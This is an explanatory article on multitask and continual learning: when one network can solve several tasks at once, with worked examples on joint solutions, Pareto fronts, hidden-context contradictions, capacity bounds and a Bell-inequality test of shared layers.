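# When a single network can solve several tasks at once: task conflict and the existence of joint solutions in multitask learning

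## What does it mean for one network to solve several tasks?

Multitask learning means training a single neural network to do several things, such as labeling the objects in a street photograph and estimating how far away they are. Engineers hope that what the network learns for one task will help it with another. But the network has only one set of adjustable numbers, so it can do well on every task only if one setting of those numbers works well for all of them, and such a setting may not exist. Much of the research on multitask learning, and on the related problem of teaching a network new tasks without making it worse at the old ones, depends on whether such a setting exists, and a good deal of that research assumes that it does.

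### Networks, losses and training

A neural network is a function made of many simple units, called neurons. The usual neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, sums the results, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The adjustable numbers, including the biases, are often called the network's weights, and w can stand for the whole list. Changing the weights generally changes the function the network computes.

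A loss measures how badly the network does. To compute it, we compare the network's output with the desired output for each training example, say by squaring the difference, and then average over all the examples. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as the height of a landscape over all possible weights.

The gradient lists the slopes of this landscape at one point, one for each weight. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats this many times.

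A task consists of a set of inputs, their desired outputs, and a loss that measures a network's error on them. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward takes the place of the desired outputs.

A common design for several tasks has a shared trunk and heads: all tasks use the same lower layers, the trunk, and each task has its own output layer, its head. A survey, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes this as the traditional outline in computer vision. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the output for task t as

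f_t(g(x; θ_shared); θ_t),

where g is the trunk, f_t is the head, and the two θ's are their weights. One of their test problems was a street scene in which the network had to assign each pixel to a kind of object, separate the individual objects, and estimate depth. Three heads can give three different answers about one photograph without any contradiction, because whoever uses the network knows which head to read. Only the trunk has to serve all three tasks.

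Joint training uses the data of all tasks at once. Its usual form is scalarisation, which minimises a fixed weighted sum of the losses, such as c·L_A + (1−c)·L_B for tasks A and B. Sequential training, also called continual training, minimises L_A alone, then starts from the resulting weights and minimises L_B alone. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates this with a standard exercise that splits a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trains a network on them in turn.

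The second stage of sequential training does nothing to keep L_A low, so the weights drift away from the values that suited task A and L_A rises. Researchers call this rise forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues recount a guess from 1986 that forgetting would be mild because the many small changes to the weights would mostly cancel in their effect on older tasks. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed the opposite, and researchers have called the phenomenon "catastrophic" ever since. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) notes that researchers now commonly treat plain sequential training as the lower reference point for a new method and joint training as the upper one.

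### Joint solutions

For each task, collect all the settings of the weights at which the loss is as low as this network can make it. Call these sets G_A and G_B. Each may contain a great many settings, since different weights can fit the same data equally well. A joint solution is a setting that belongs to both sets, or, with more tasks, to all of them:

w ∈ G_A ∩ G_B.

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) define the sets this way, and their basic assumption is that the intersection is not empty. They observe that if it is empty, learning the tasks in sequence without forgetting is infeasible.

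Two toy cases show both possibilities. In the first, the network has a single weight w, and the losses are

L_A = (w−1)² and L_B = (w+1)².

Task A is at its best only at w = 1 and task B only at w = −1, so there is no joint solution. In the second case the network has two weights, and the losses are

L_A = (w₁−1)² and L_B = (w₂+1)².

Now G_A is the line w₁ = 1 and G_B is the line w₂ = −1. They cross at the joint solution, (1, −1), where both losses are zero.

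With one weight, sequential training reaches w = 1 and then moves to w = −1, which raises L_A from 0 to 4. Joint training with equal weighting settles at w = 0, where each loss is 1. With two weights, both procedures end at (1, −1). Sequential training works in this case because each task changes a different weight, whereas tasks that share a trunk normally change the same weights.

*The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) argues that the more the tasks differ, the more likely the intersection is to be empty. This seems right as a tendency, but the difference between tasks does not by itself determine whether the intersection is empty. In both toy cases, the two tasks have their optima at opposite numbers, but only one of the networks can represent both numbers at once.

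For most purposes, near-optimal performance on every task is enough. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, allow for this with a tolerance ε. For each task, they take the set of weights whose average loss is at most ε, and they ask whether these sets have a point in common. In the one-weight case, task A's set runs from 1−√ε to 1+√ε and task B's from −1−√ε to −1+√ε. The two intervals share no point until ε reaches 1, when they meet at w = 0. Whether a joint solution exists therefore depends on the tolerance, and a claim that one exists is incomplete without it. Where even the best weights leave some loss on a task, as happens when the labels contain random errors, it makes more sense to measure the tolerance from that lowest loss than from zero.

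There is no quick general test for whether the sets intersect. Peng and colleagues point out that the question is NP-hard even when every set is a simple polytope (a flat-sided body). This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. With a real network, researchers do not know the sets to begin with, so they mostly learn that a joint solution exists by finding one. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

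### The Pareto front

Without a joint solution, it is unclear which weights are best. In the one-weight case, w = 0.5 is better than w = 0 for task A and worse for task B. Sener and Koltun note that nobody can rank two such settings without deciding how much each task matters.

Some settings are still clearly bad. At w = 2 the losses are 1 and 9, while at w = 1 they are 0 and 4, which is better on both tasks. One setting dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of losses that the Pareto optimal settings produce. In the one-weight case, every w from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and the front is a curve of pairs (L_A, L_B) that runs from (0, 4) through (1, 1) to (4, 0). Minimising c·L_A + (1−c)·L_B gives w = 2c−1, so c determines the point on this curve.

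When a joint solution exists, the Pareto front is a single point. Let w* be a joint solution and let w be any other setting of the weights. By definition, w cannot have a lower loss than w* on any task. If w has a higher loss on some task, then w* dominates it and w is not Pareto optimal. Otherwise, w has the same losses as w* and is also a joint solution. Many settings of the weights may therefore be Pareto optimal, but they all have the same loss on each task. *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) likewise describes the assumption of a common minimiser as one that collapses the front to a point.

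Peng and colleagues conclude that if a joint solution exists, the minimisers of any positively weighted sum of the task losses are exactly the joint solutions. In the two-weight case, the sum c(w₁−1)² + (1−c)(w₂+1)² is lowest at (1, −1) for every c strictly between 0 and 1. The task weights c and 1−c, which set priorities in the one-weight case, do not affect where this minimum lies, though they can still affect how quickly gradient descent reaches it.

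### Three different failures

Researchers use the term task interference when training the same weights on one task worsens performance on another, and negative transfer when a network does worse on a task after joint training than it would have after training on that task alone. Neither term identifies the cause. There are at least three possible causes, which people often confuse: the tasks may contradict each other, the network may have too little capacity, or training may have failed to find a joint solution that exists.

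A network with one weight, w, that takes a number x and returns wx is enough to tell them apart. Task A has one example, with input 1 and desired output 1, so its squared error is (w−1)².

Let task B have the same input as task A, 1, but desired output −1. Its squared error is (w+1)², which gives the one-weight case above. No function returns both 1 and −1 for the same input, so a larger network would not help. Tasks are contradictory when they require different outputs for the same input and nothing in the input identifies the task. He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019) make the general argument for tasks that depend on a hidden context in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*. The contradiction goes away if the input identifies the task. For example, let the input be (1, 0) for task A and (0, 1) for task B, and let the network return w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The losses are then those of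 the two-weight case, which has a joint solution.

If task B instead has input −1 and desired output 1, the network returns −w, and the squared error is (−w−1)², which equals (w+1)². The losses are the same as for the contradictory pair, yet many functions fit both examples, including the constant function 1. This network cannot represent any of them. With a bias, it returns wx + b, and w = 0, b = 1 solves both tasks. The original network lacked capacity, which is how many different functions the network, or the part of it that the tasks share, can represent. Researchers often measure capacity by the width of the layers. The two losses, as functions of w, are not enough to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of capacity. To do that, one has to look at the data, or enlarge the network and see whether it can then solve both tasks.

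Whether a network lacks capacity depends on its size. By the universal approximation theorem, as Petersen and Zech state it, a network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not specify how many neurons this takes. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) appeals to results of this kind when it assumes that one network can correctly classify the training sets of all its tasks, and it calls the assumption significantly milder for deep networks than for linear ones. That is fair, as long as no input appears with two different labels. But the assumption covers only training data, and weights that are a joint solution on the training examples can still do badly on new ones. Petersen and Zech treat this as a separate problem, generalisation.

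Training can also miss a joint solution that the network can represent. If the network is still wx + b and task A is unchanged, but the other task has input 0 and desired output 1, then w = 0, b = 1 again solves both. Training on task A first, from w = b = 0, raises w and b equally, because their gradients are the same, until each reaches ½. Training on the other task then raises b to 1 and leaves w at ½. The network now returns 1.5 for input 1, so the loss on task A has risen from 0 to 0.25. Joint training does find the solution here, because the sum of the two losses is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at w = 0, b = 1.

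Even joint training has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss, because the loss landscapes of deep networks are not bowl-shaped. Petersen and Zech explain that gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, which is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest point overall, or at a saddle point, where the surface is level but slopes down in some direction. They add that the result is still often good in practice, and much of their book is about why.

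Comparing training methods can help diagnose why a network fails to solve several tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, and they conclude that limited capacity does not cause the forgetting. This inference is sound, because successful joint training shows that a joint solution exists, at least to the tolerance reached. But when joint training fails, any of the three causes may be responsible.

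### The usual assumption

*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) compares the weights found by joint and sequential training. It considers only cases where a joint solution exists and refers readers to He and colleagues for the others. This restriction makes sense because both procedures can then look for a joint solution, and one can ask why sequential training misses it. When no joint solution exists, joint training looks for a compromise, and even a perfect sequential method would have to sacrifice performance on some task.

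Theorists often make the same choice. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) assumes that some weights solve all the tasks perfectly and describes this assumption as common in the theory of continual learning, though it also mentions work that allows noise in the labels. Nair and colleagues, however, call the assumption strong and argue that tasks rarely share a global minimiser in practice, which makes some forgetting inevitable. Sener and Koltun also think that tasks usually compete.

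The two camps may disagree more about wording than about substance. A large network could easily have no setting of its weights that is exactly optimal for every task, but many that are within a small tolerance of optimal on all of them. For contradictory tasks, however, the smallest achievable tolerance can be large, and enlarging the network will not reduce it.

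## When do tasks contradict each other, whatever the size of the network?

A larger network cannot solve contradictory tasks, as in the earlier example with desired outputs 1 and −1. The same problem arises whenever the right answer depends on information missing from the network's input.

### The hidden-context argument

He and colleagues state the argument in terms of a hidden context. Let the desired output at time t be

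y_t = f(x_t, c_t),

where x_t is the input and c_t is a context that the network does not receive, such as which task is under way. Suppose that at times t and s the inputs are the same, but the contexts differ and so do the desired outputs. The network returns one output for that input. If the output equals y_t, it cannot equal y_s, so no setting of the weights fits both observations.

He and colleagues questioned the usual assumption that a joint solution exists, which was shared even by methods that didn't need to be told when the task changed. A hidden context can make this assumption false, and they conclude that forgetting is then unavoidable unless the network can infer the context. They are right, though "forgetting" is slightly misleading here, because joint training would not preserve both answers either.

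Whether tasks contradict each other depends partly on what the input contains, and can also depend on which inputs one checks. Suppose two offices label handwritten digits with different codes, and each office has its own images. No image appears twice, so a large enough network could memorise both training sets. But a new image doesn't show which code to use, so the tasks contradict each other on new images.

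Checking every pair of tasks is enough to find any contradiction. If every two tasks require the same output on each input they share, then a single function satisfies all the tasks, because it can return that output for each input. Checking pairs is not enough when the network's capacity is limited. For example, if fitting each of the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a separate task, a straight line wx + b can fit any two of them but not all three.

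### What a contradiction costs

For a single input, the unavoidable loss is easy to calculate. Suppose the desired output is +1 in a share p of cases and −1 in the rest, and the network returns a. The average squared error is

p(a−1)² + (1−p)(a+1)² = a² − 2(2p−1)a + 1.

The average loss is lowest at a = 2p−1, where it equals 4p(1−p). With p = 1/2, the best output is 0 and the average loss is 1, as in the one-weight example of the previous section. With p = 0.9, the best output is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.36. The error is then 0.04 on the more common task, whose target is +1, and 3.24 on the rarer task, whose target is −1.

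Networks that choose between categories usually output probabilities, and their usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the network gives +1 the probability q, the average loss is

−p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q).

The loss is lowest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of p. This is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), at p = 1/2, and 0.325 nats at p = 0.9.

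Neither formula contains the network's width, because on this input the weights affect the loss only through one number, a or q.

Adding an input bit that names the task removes the contradiction, as before. The minimum squared error falls to 0, and the cross-entropy can come as close to 0 as we like. At p = 1/2, this lowers the cross-entropy limit by 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is the information the task label supplies. If the label is wrong in a tenth of cases, the answers split 90–10 for each value of the label, so the minimum squared error is 0.36 and the minimum cross-entropy is 0.325 nats.

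Random labelling errors produce the same figures. If the same input is labelled +1 half the time and −1 half the time, a network cannot distinguish a hidden task from random labels. Only when there is a hidden task can adding information to the input make the label predictable.

### Ways to name the task

With separate heads, the person who chooses which head to read supplies the bit that identifies the task, but the trunk computes the same features from an input whichever task is chosen. If the input includes a task label, the trunk receives that bit too, so the network can treat the two tasks differently from the first layer. Both methods require someone to know the task when the network is used.

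A language model can receive the label as an instruction. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two flags used with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. The flag /think calls for long reasoning before the answer, and /no_think calls for a direct answer. A prompt without a flag counts as /think. Without this convention, the same question could require two different responses.

The flag removes the contradiction, but training may still fail to separate the two behaviours. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning answers only, on direct answers only, and on a mixture. On 500 mathematics problems, the direct-only model averaged 430 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. When told not to think, the mixed model averaged 2,971, and reasoning leaked into its answers, which were full of words such as "wait".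 But it was also more accurate, at 77% against 53%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports similar leaks in models that handle images as well as text.

Since the flag is in the input, the cause must be capacity or training. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of part of every layer and used the flag to select the copy. On difficult competition problems, the direct answers of a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model fell from 8,665 tokens with ordinary training on the same data to 4,101 with this design, and their accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. The design both adds weights and separates some of the training updates, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

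Another option is to use separate networks. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, noted that the Qwen developers had split reasoning and direct answering into separate models three months after releasing the hybrid. Users then specify the task by choosing a model. Several newer Qwen models combine the two modes again. The model settings in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) include a switch between the modes for these models and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

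### Inferring the task from recent examples

Sometimes no task label is available, but the task can be inferred from recent examples. He et al. propose a two-part design. The "what" part takes recent inputs with their correct outputs and computes a representation of the current task. The "how" part turns that representation into a model for the task, which processes the new input. In effect, the recent examples become part of the input, so the same image can lead to different outputs depending on the task representation. This requires the task to stay the same for a while or to change gradually.

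The two parts also learn from tasks that arrive one after another, so they too are prone to forgetting. To limit this, He and colleagues trained them with Bayesian gradient descent, which estimates the uncertainty of each weight and changes the more certain weights more slowly. They built three versions: one adjusts the task model's weights from a learned starting point, another adjusts a mask that multiplies those weights, and the third adjusts the proportions in which the model mixes ten shared components.

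They compared these networks with ordinary networks trained by Bayesian gradient descent or by Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. Before each test, every network could take five gradient steps on a small batch of examples from the task being tested, so the ordinary networks had access to the same clue.

In the first experiment, the networks learned ten random sine curves in turn. These tasks contradict each other because the curves have different heights at almost every point. All the networks fitted the last curve almost perfectly. When given examples from the third curve, only the two-part networks quickly recovered it.

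The second experiment used images of handwritten digits and five tasks, each shuffling the ten labels differently. After training on all five, the ordinary networks were at chance level on the first four, while the two-part networks recalled them within five steps. Two random shufflings give the same label to one digit in ten on average, so a fixed network that has learned the last task perfectly should be right about a tenth of the time on each earlier task, which is roughly chance level. Protecting the old weights better could not have raised this score without lowering the score on the last task.

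He and colleagues then replayed the tasks for ten steps each. Each time the task changed, the accuracy of the two-part networks dropped because the latest examples still came from the previous task, but it was nearly perfect again one step later. The ordinary networks had to relearn each task from scratch.

The third experiment shows why poor scores on old tasks do not prove a contradiction. The networks learned ten alphabets in turn, with 20 characters from each and one output layer of 200 units. A character's shape reveals its alphabet, so the tasks do not conflict. Yet an ordinary network trained by Bayesian gradient descent scored zero on the first nine alphabets. These scores came from the way the network was trained, since with a separate head for each alphabet it did about as well as the two-part networks did with one head.

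For these reasons, He and colleagues propose that researchers measure how quickly a network recovers an old task when given a cue, instead of how much it has forgotten without one. For contradictory tasks this seems clearly better, because no network can pass a test that gives no cue. This measure is less useful where correct answers arrive late or never, or where the first mistake after a change of task has serious consequences.

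### Tasks that disagree on some inputs only

Many tasks agree on most inputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter built for one group of people and then used by somebody else. Suppose two users receive the same mail and disagree only about newsletters, which make up a tenth of it. A single filter that does not take the user's identity as an input can classify all the other mail correctly, but it will misclassify each newsletter for one of the users. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.1. If the filter is wrong about half the newsletters for each user, both error rates are 0.05, so a joint solution exists at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

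Ben-David and colleagues have a name for this kind of quantity. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on a source domain, which has plenty of labelled data, and on a target domain, which has little or none. The ideal joint hypothesis is the classifier with the lowest sum of the two, within whatever class of classifiers one has chosen, and that lowest sum is λ. For the two users, λ is 0.1 if the class is rich enough. Leaving out a term for the finite size of the samples, they prove that

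ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ,

where d measures how far the inputs of the two domains differ in ways that matter to this class. The bound explains when training on the source can be enough. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains, and low error on the source is no assurance of low error on the target.

λ covers both contradictions and limited capacity. To separate them, imagine a class that contains every possible function. Only contradictions are left, and if each domain has a fixed yes-or-no label for every input,

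λ = Σ min(P_S(x), P_T(x)),

where the sum runs over the inputs x that the domains label differently, and P_S(x) and P_T(x) are their frequencies. For each such input, the best classifier accepts the error in the domain where the input is rarer. An input that occurs in only one domain costs nothing. Any further increase in λ for a smaller class comes from that class's limits.

In practice λ is hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it well would not need the source data. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of books, kitchenware and other products, they treated λ as negligible. This was reasonable because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product.

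Domain-adversarial training pushes a network's lower layers to hide which domain an input came from. This may remove information that distinguished two cases, creating a contradiction for the upper layers that was not in the original inputs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites earlier work in which the lowest joint error was much higher on features from domain-adversarial training than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

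### Contradictory objectives in language models

Preference training, which teaches a language model from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, can give the model directly contradictory tasks, because which response is better can depend on the standard. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) label the same pair of responses separately for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and define a conflict as a pair on which two labels differ. On such a pair, they write, the model "cannot agree with both objectives".

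Their loss is the cross-entropy between the label and a probability q, which depends on how far training has shifted the model towards one response relative to the other. The earlier calculation therefore applies. With two opposite labels of equal weight, the average loss has a minimum of 0.693 nats at q = 1/2, where the model's relative preference between the two responses is the same as before training.

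Conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs that their method selected for labelling in a dataset with two objectives, 29–44% in one with four, and 58–80% in one with five. These rates do not describe preference data in general, because the method favours pairs on which the model disagrees with some objective.

Even so, leaving out the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Three things make this less surprising. The method obtains labels for one objective at a time, so a conflicting pair need not enter training with both labels. A label also records only which response is better, not by how much, and the gap may be large for one objective and tiny for the other. And the model can write a third response that is both more helpful and less harmful than either of the two. On the two-objective dataset, the full method improved both rewards for Qwen3.5-9B,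 one of the three models tested. Opposite labels on a pair contradict each other in the loss on that pair, but they do not prove that the objectives are incompatible.

A task label only partly solves this problem. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as often anti-correlated, and mentions methods that train one model to follow stated weights for the objectives. This works when a user wants one balance and can ask for it. But if every response has to be both helpful and harmless, there is no hidden context for a label to supply. Both objectives apply at once, and where they conflict, somebody has to choose a point on the Pareto front.

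Some reported conflicts between these objectives may have other causes. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, which score responses for use in later training, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model scored correctly, the mixed models also scored 57% correctly on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This is a demanding standard because it compares the mixed models with the combined successes of the single-objective models. Each comparison in the training data also belongs to only one objective, so the same pair does not systematically have opposite labels. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are small by current standards, so limited capacity could explain part of the result.

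## How large must a network be before it can solve all the tasks?

When tasks do not contradict each other, a large enough network can solve them all, at least on the training data. How large it must be depends on how much the tasks have in common. Theorists can calculate this size exactly for linear networks, but they have to estimate it from experiments for the networks people use in practice. Those experiments can rarely show whether a network failed because it was too small or because training went wrong.

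### The linear case

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analyse a network with one shared layer of q units and a separate head for each of k regression tasks (tasks whose desired output is a number). Each shared unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and each head computes a weighted sum of the shared units. The predictions for task i on all n training examples are

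XWa_i,

where X holds the inputs, W the weights of the shared layer and a_i the weights of the head.

Let y_i be the desired outputs for task i, and let ŷ_i be the best predictions that any linear function of the inputs can make. The squared error then splits into two parts:

‖XWa_i − y_i‖² = ‖XWa_i − ŷ_i‖² + ‖ŷ_i − y_i‖².

The first part is the excess loss, which is how much sharing the layer increases task i's loss. It is zero for every task at a joint solution. No linear network can reduce the second part.

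If q ≥ k, a joint solution is easy to construct. For each task i, unit i computes the best prediction, and head i uses only that unit. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves the same result for tasks that each have their own inputs.

If there are fewer shared units than tasks (q < k) and the optimal predictions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then there is no joint solution. Each head can produce only a weighted sum of the q lists of numbers from the shared units, and weighted sums of q lists cannot include k linearly independent lists.

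Independence matters because two units can serve three tasks if ŷ₃ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂. Hu and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change can make the optimal predictions independent, provided there are at least k examples. An exact joint solution for the three tasks then needs a third unit, but two units still come very close to optimal on all of them. Since such a small change can increase the width needed for an exact solution, the width needed for a stated tolerance is usually more useful.

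When the shared layer is too narrow, the singular value decomposition gives the best compromise. The optimal predictions form a table with n rows, one for each example, and k columns, one for each task. The decomposition splits this table into a sum of components. Each component is one pattern of predictions across the examples, multiplied by a different amount for each task, and the patterns are perpendicular. The first component captures as much of the table as any single pattern can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The size of a component is its singular value.

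A shared layer of q units can reproduce q patterns. If all tasks count equally, the best choice is to keep the q components with the largest singular values, which gives the best rank-q approximation of the table. The total excess loss is then the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. If the tasks have different weights, one first multiplies each column by the square root of its task's weight. With three or more tasks, however, some Pareto optimal compromises may be impossible to reach with any choice of weights.

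Suppose two tasks have optimal predictions that, drawn as arrows, have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. With one shared unit, all predictions lie along a single line, and each task's head only sets the position on that line. If the line makes an angle φ with a task's arrow, the nearest point on it has an excess loss of sin²φ. A line halfway between the arrows is 30 degrees from each, so both tasks have an excess loss of 0.25. A line along the first arrow gives 0 for the first task and 0.75 for the second. The squared singular values in this example are 1.5 and 0.5, and the smaller one, which a one-unit network drops, equals the sum of the two losses for the halfway line. With two shared units, both excess losses are 0. One unit is therefore enough if the tolerance for each task is 0.25, but any smaller tolerance requires two.

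The loss that the balanced compromise adds to each task depends strongly on the angle. It is less than 0.008 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees it falls back to zero, because one head can multiply the shared unit's output by a positive number and the other by a negative one.

The worst case for tasks of this kind is an example from Wu, Zhang and Ré, in which k tasks have mutually perpendicular optimal predictions of length 1. With r shared units, the total excess loss is k − r, so each missing unit adds as much loss as failing one task completely.

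### Wide nonlinear networks

No comparable formula gives the minimum width of a nonlinear network, but Hu and colleagues prove an upper bound. If each of k tasks has n training examples, a single shared layer of nk units is enough to fit every example of every task. The units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the proof, each task has its own block of n units, which is enough to fit its n examples, and its head gives zero weight to the other tasks' blocks. The result requires only that no input appears twice with different labels in the same task.

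This method would use 10,000 units for ten tasks with 1,000 examples each, but far fewer are often enough. If all the tasks use the same n inputs, n units are enough for any number of tasks. One can choose the shared layer so that its units produce linearly independent outputs on the n inputs, which gives each head n weights to satisfy n equations.

Like the universal approximation theorem, these results do not guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable weights or that the network will do well on new examples. In the block construction, learning one task does not help with the others, because the network amounts to k separate single-task networks placed side by side.

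Similarly, Wu, Zhang and Ré argue that in a linear network, no information passes between tasks once the shared layer has a unit for every task. The network may then overfit a task with few examples, meaning it fits noise in that task's training data, when it could have used what it learned from the other tasks. They recommend a shared layer smaller than the single-task layers combined.

Their experiments supported this advice for the networks of the time. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language network, on six text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. When the tasks were trained separately, the best layer sizes added up to 1,205, while the best size for joint training was 100. Joint training raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, although accuracy fell on two of the tasks, by seven points on one.

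This advice probably does not apply to large nonlinear networks. A linear network with enough units has only one optimal function for each task, provided the data determine it, so transfer is impossible. A wide nonlinear network can fit the same training data in many ways, and training may find a solution in which the tasks share features. The block construction proves that a joint solution exists, but it is a poor guide to which one training finds.

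### A test borrowed from physics

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an inequality from physics to look for the size at which a shared layer becomes large enough in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*. In 1964 John Bell showed that if a hidden variable fixes the results of measurements in advance, and the choice of measurement in one place does not affect the result in another, the correlations between the results must stay within certain limits. The CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is a simple limit of this kind. In the neural version, the outputs of the shared layer take the place of the hidden variable.

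There are four tasks, a₁ and a₂ on one side and b₁ and b₂ on the other. For each input, let A₁ be +1 if the answer to a₁ is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and define A₂, B₁ and B₂ in the same way. Let E_ij be the average of A_i·B_j over the inputs, and let

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

If every input has one value for each of the four outcomes, S must lie between −2 and 2. The proof takes a few lines. For a single input, the four products add up to

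A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

Since B₁ and B₂ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2, so its average must lie between −2 and 2.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single network with four heads always obeys this bound, however badly it performs. They therefore trained four separate networks of the same size, one for each pairing of an a-task with a b-task, and measured each pair's correlation in its own network. S can then exceed 2, but only if the outcomes from the four networks are inconsistent with one another. This can happen, for instance, if a network does well on a₂ when it is paired with b₁ but badly when it is paired with b₂.

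In the main experiment, the input was four bits, X₁ to X₄. Task a₁ was to report X₁, and task a₂ was to report whether X₁ and X₂ differ (XOR). Tasks b₁ and b₂ were the same for X₃ and X₄. The XOR tasks are harder because they require a nonlinear combination of the bits. Each network had one shared layer, and the researchers trained every pairing 100 times at each width, with different random starting weights. The averages were as follows.

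| Width | E₁₁ | E₁₂ | E₂₁ | E₂₂ | S | Runs with near-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 7–20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

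At width 3, the networks nearly solved the three easier pairings but not the pairing of the two XOR tasks. The formula subtracts the correlation for the XOR pairing, so S rose above 2. Ordinary accuracy on a₂ also depended on its partner, at 96% with b₁ but 88% with b₂.

According to Wu, Zhao and colleagues, a value above 2 means that the network has too little capacity, that what it learns on a task depends on the partner task, or both. Their proof supports the claim that at least one of these holds. They also treat limited capacity as an important cause, because the values above 2 disappeared in wider networks.

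The results at width 4 show that this further step needs care. S was still significantly above 2, but the networks did not lack capacity. Two ReLU units are enough for one XOR task, because

max(0, X₁ + X₂) − 2·max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1)

is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Four units can therefore solve both XOR tasks, and about half the runs did reach near-zero loss. The other runs missed a joint solution that their networks could represent, so the violation at this width came from training. At width 3, where no run succeeded, a real lack of capacity is the more likely explanation.

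A value of 2 or less is even less informative. At width 2, S was 1.74 although no run had solved the tasks. If the networks answer everything correctly, all four correlations are 1 and S is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. If the four correlations all equal some lower number c, S is 2c, so networks that are equally poor on all four also pass the test by staying below 2. The return of S to 2 in wide networks therefore adds no information beyond the fact that they had solved the tasks. The share of successful runs is more useful than S for finding the width a network needs.

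No network in this experiment learned all four tasks together, so the experiment did not measure how wide a network must be to do so. Six units are enough to solve all four, because on each side one unit can copy the first bit and two can compute the XOR.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in larger networks. In one experiment, they used images of two handwritten digits side by side. The easy tasks were to say whether the left digit was a 0 and whether the right digit was a 1, and the hard tasks were to identify each digit. In networks with four shared layers, S reached 2.96 at a width of 32 channels and fell to 2.00 at 96. At the peak, accuracy at spotting a 0 on the left was 100% when paired with the easy task on the right, but 92% when paired with the hard one. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, so the network barely learned the easy task when it was paired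 with the hard one.

Capacity may not have been the only limit here either. The networks were trained for 50 passes over 4,000 images in batches of 512, or about 400 weight updates. A small network might have solved more of the tasks with longer training.

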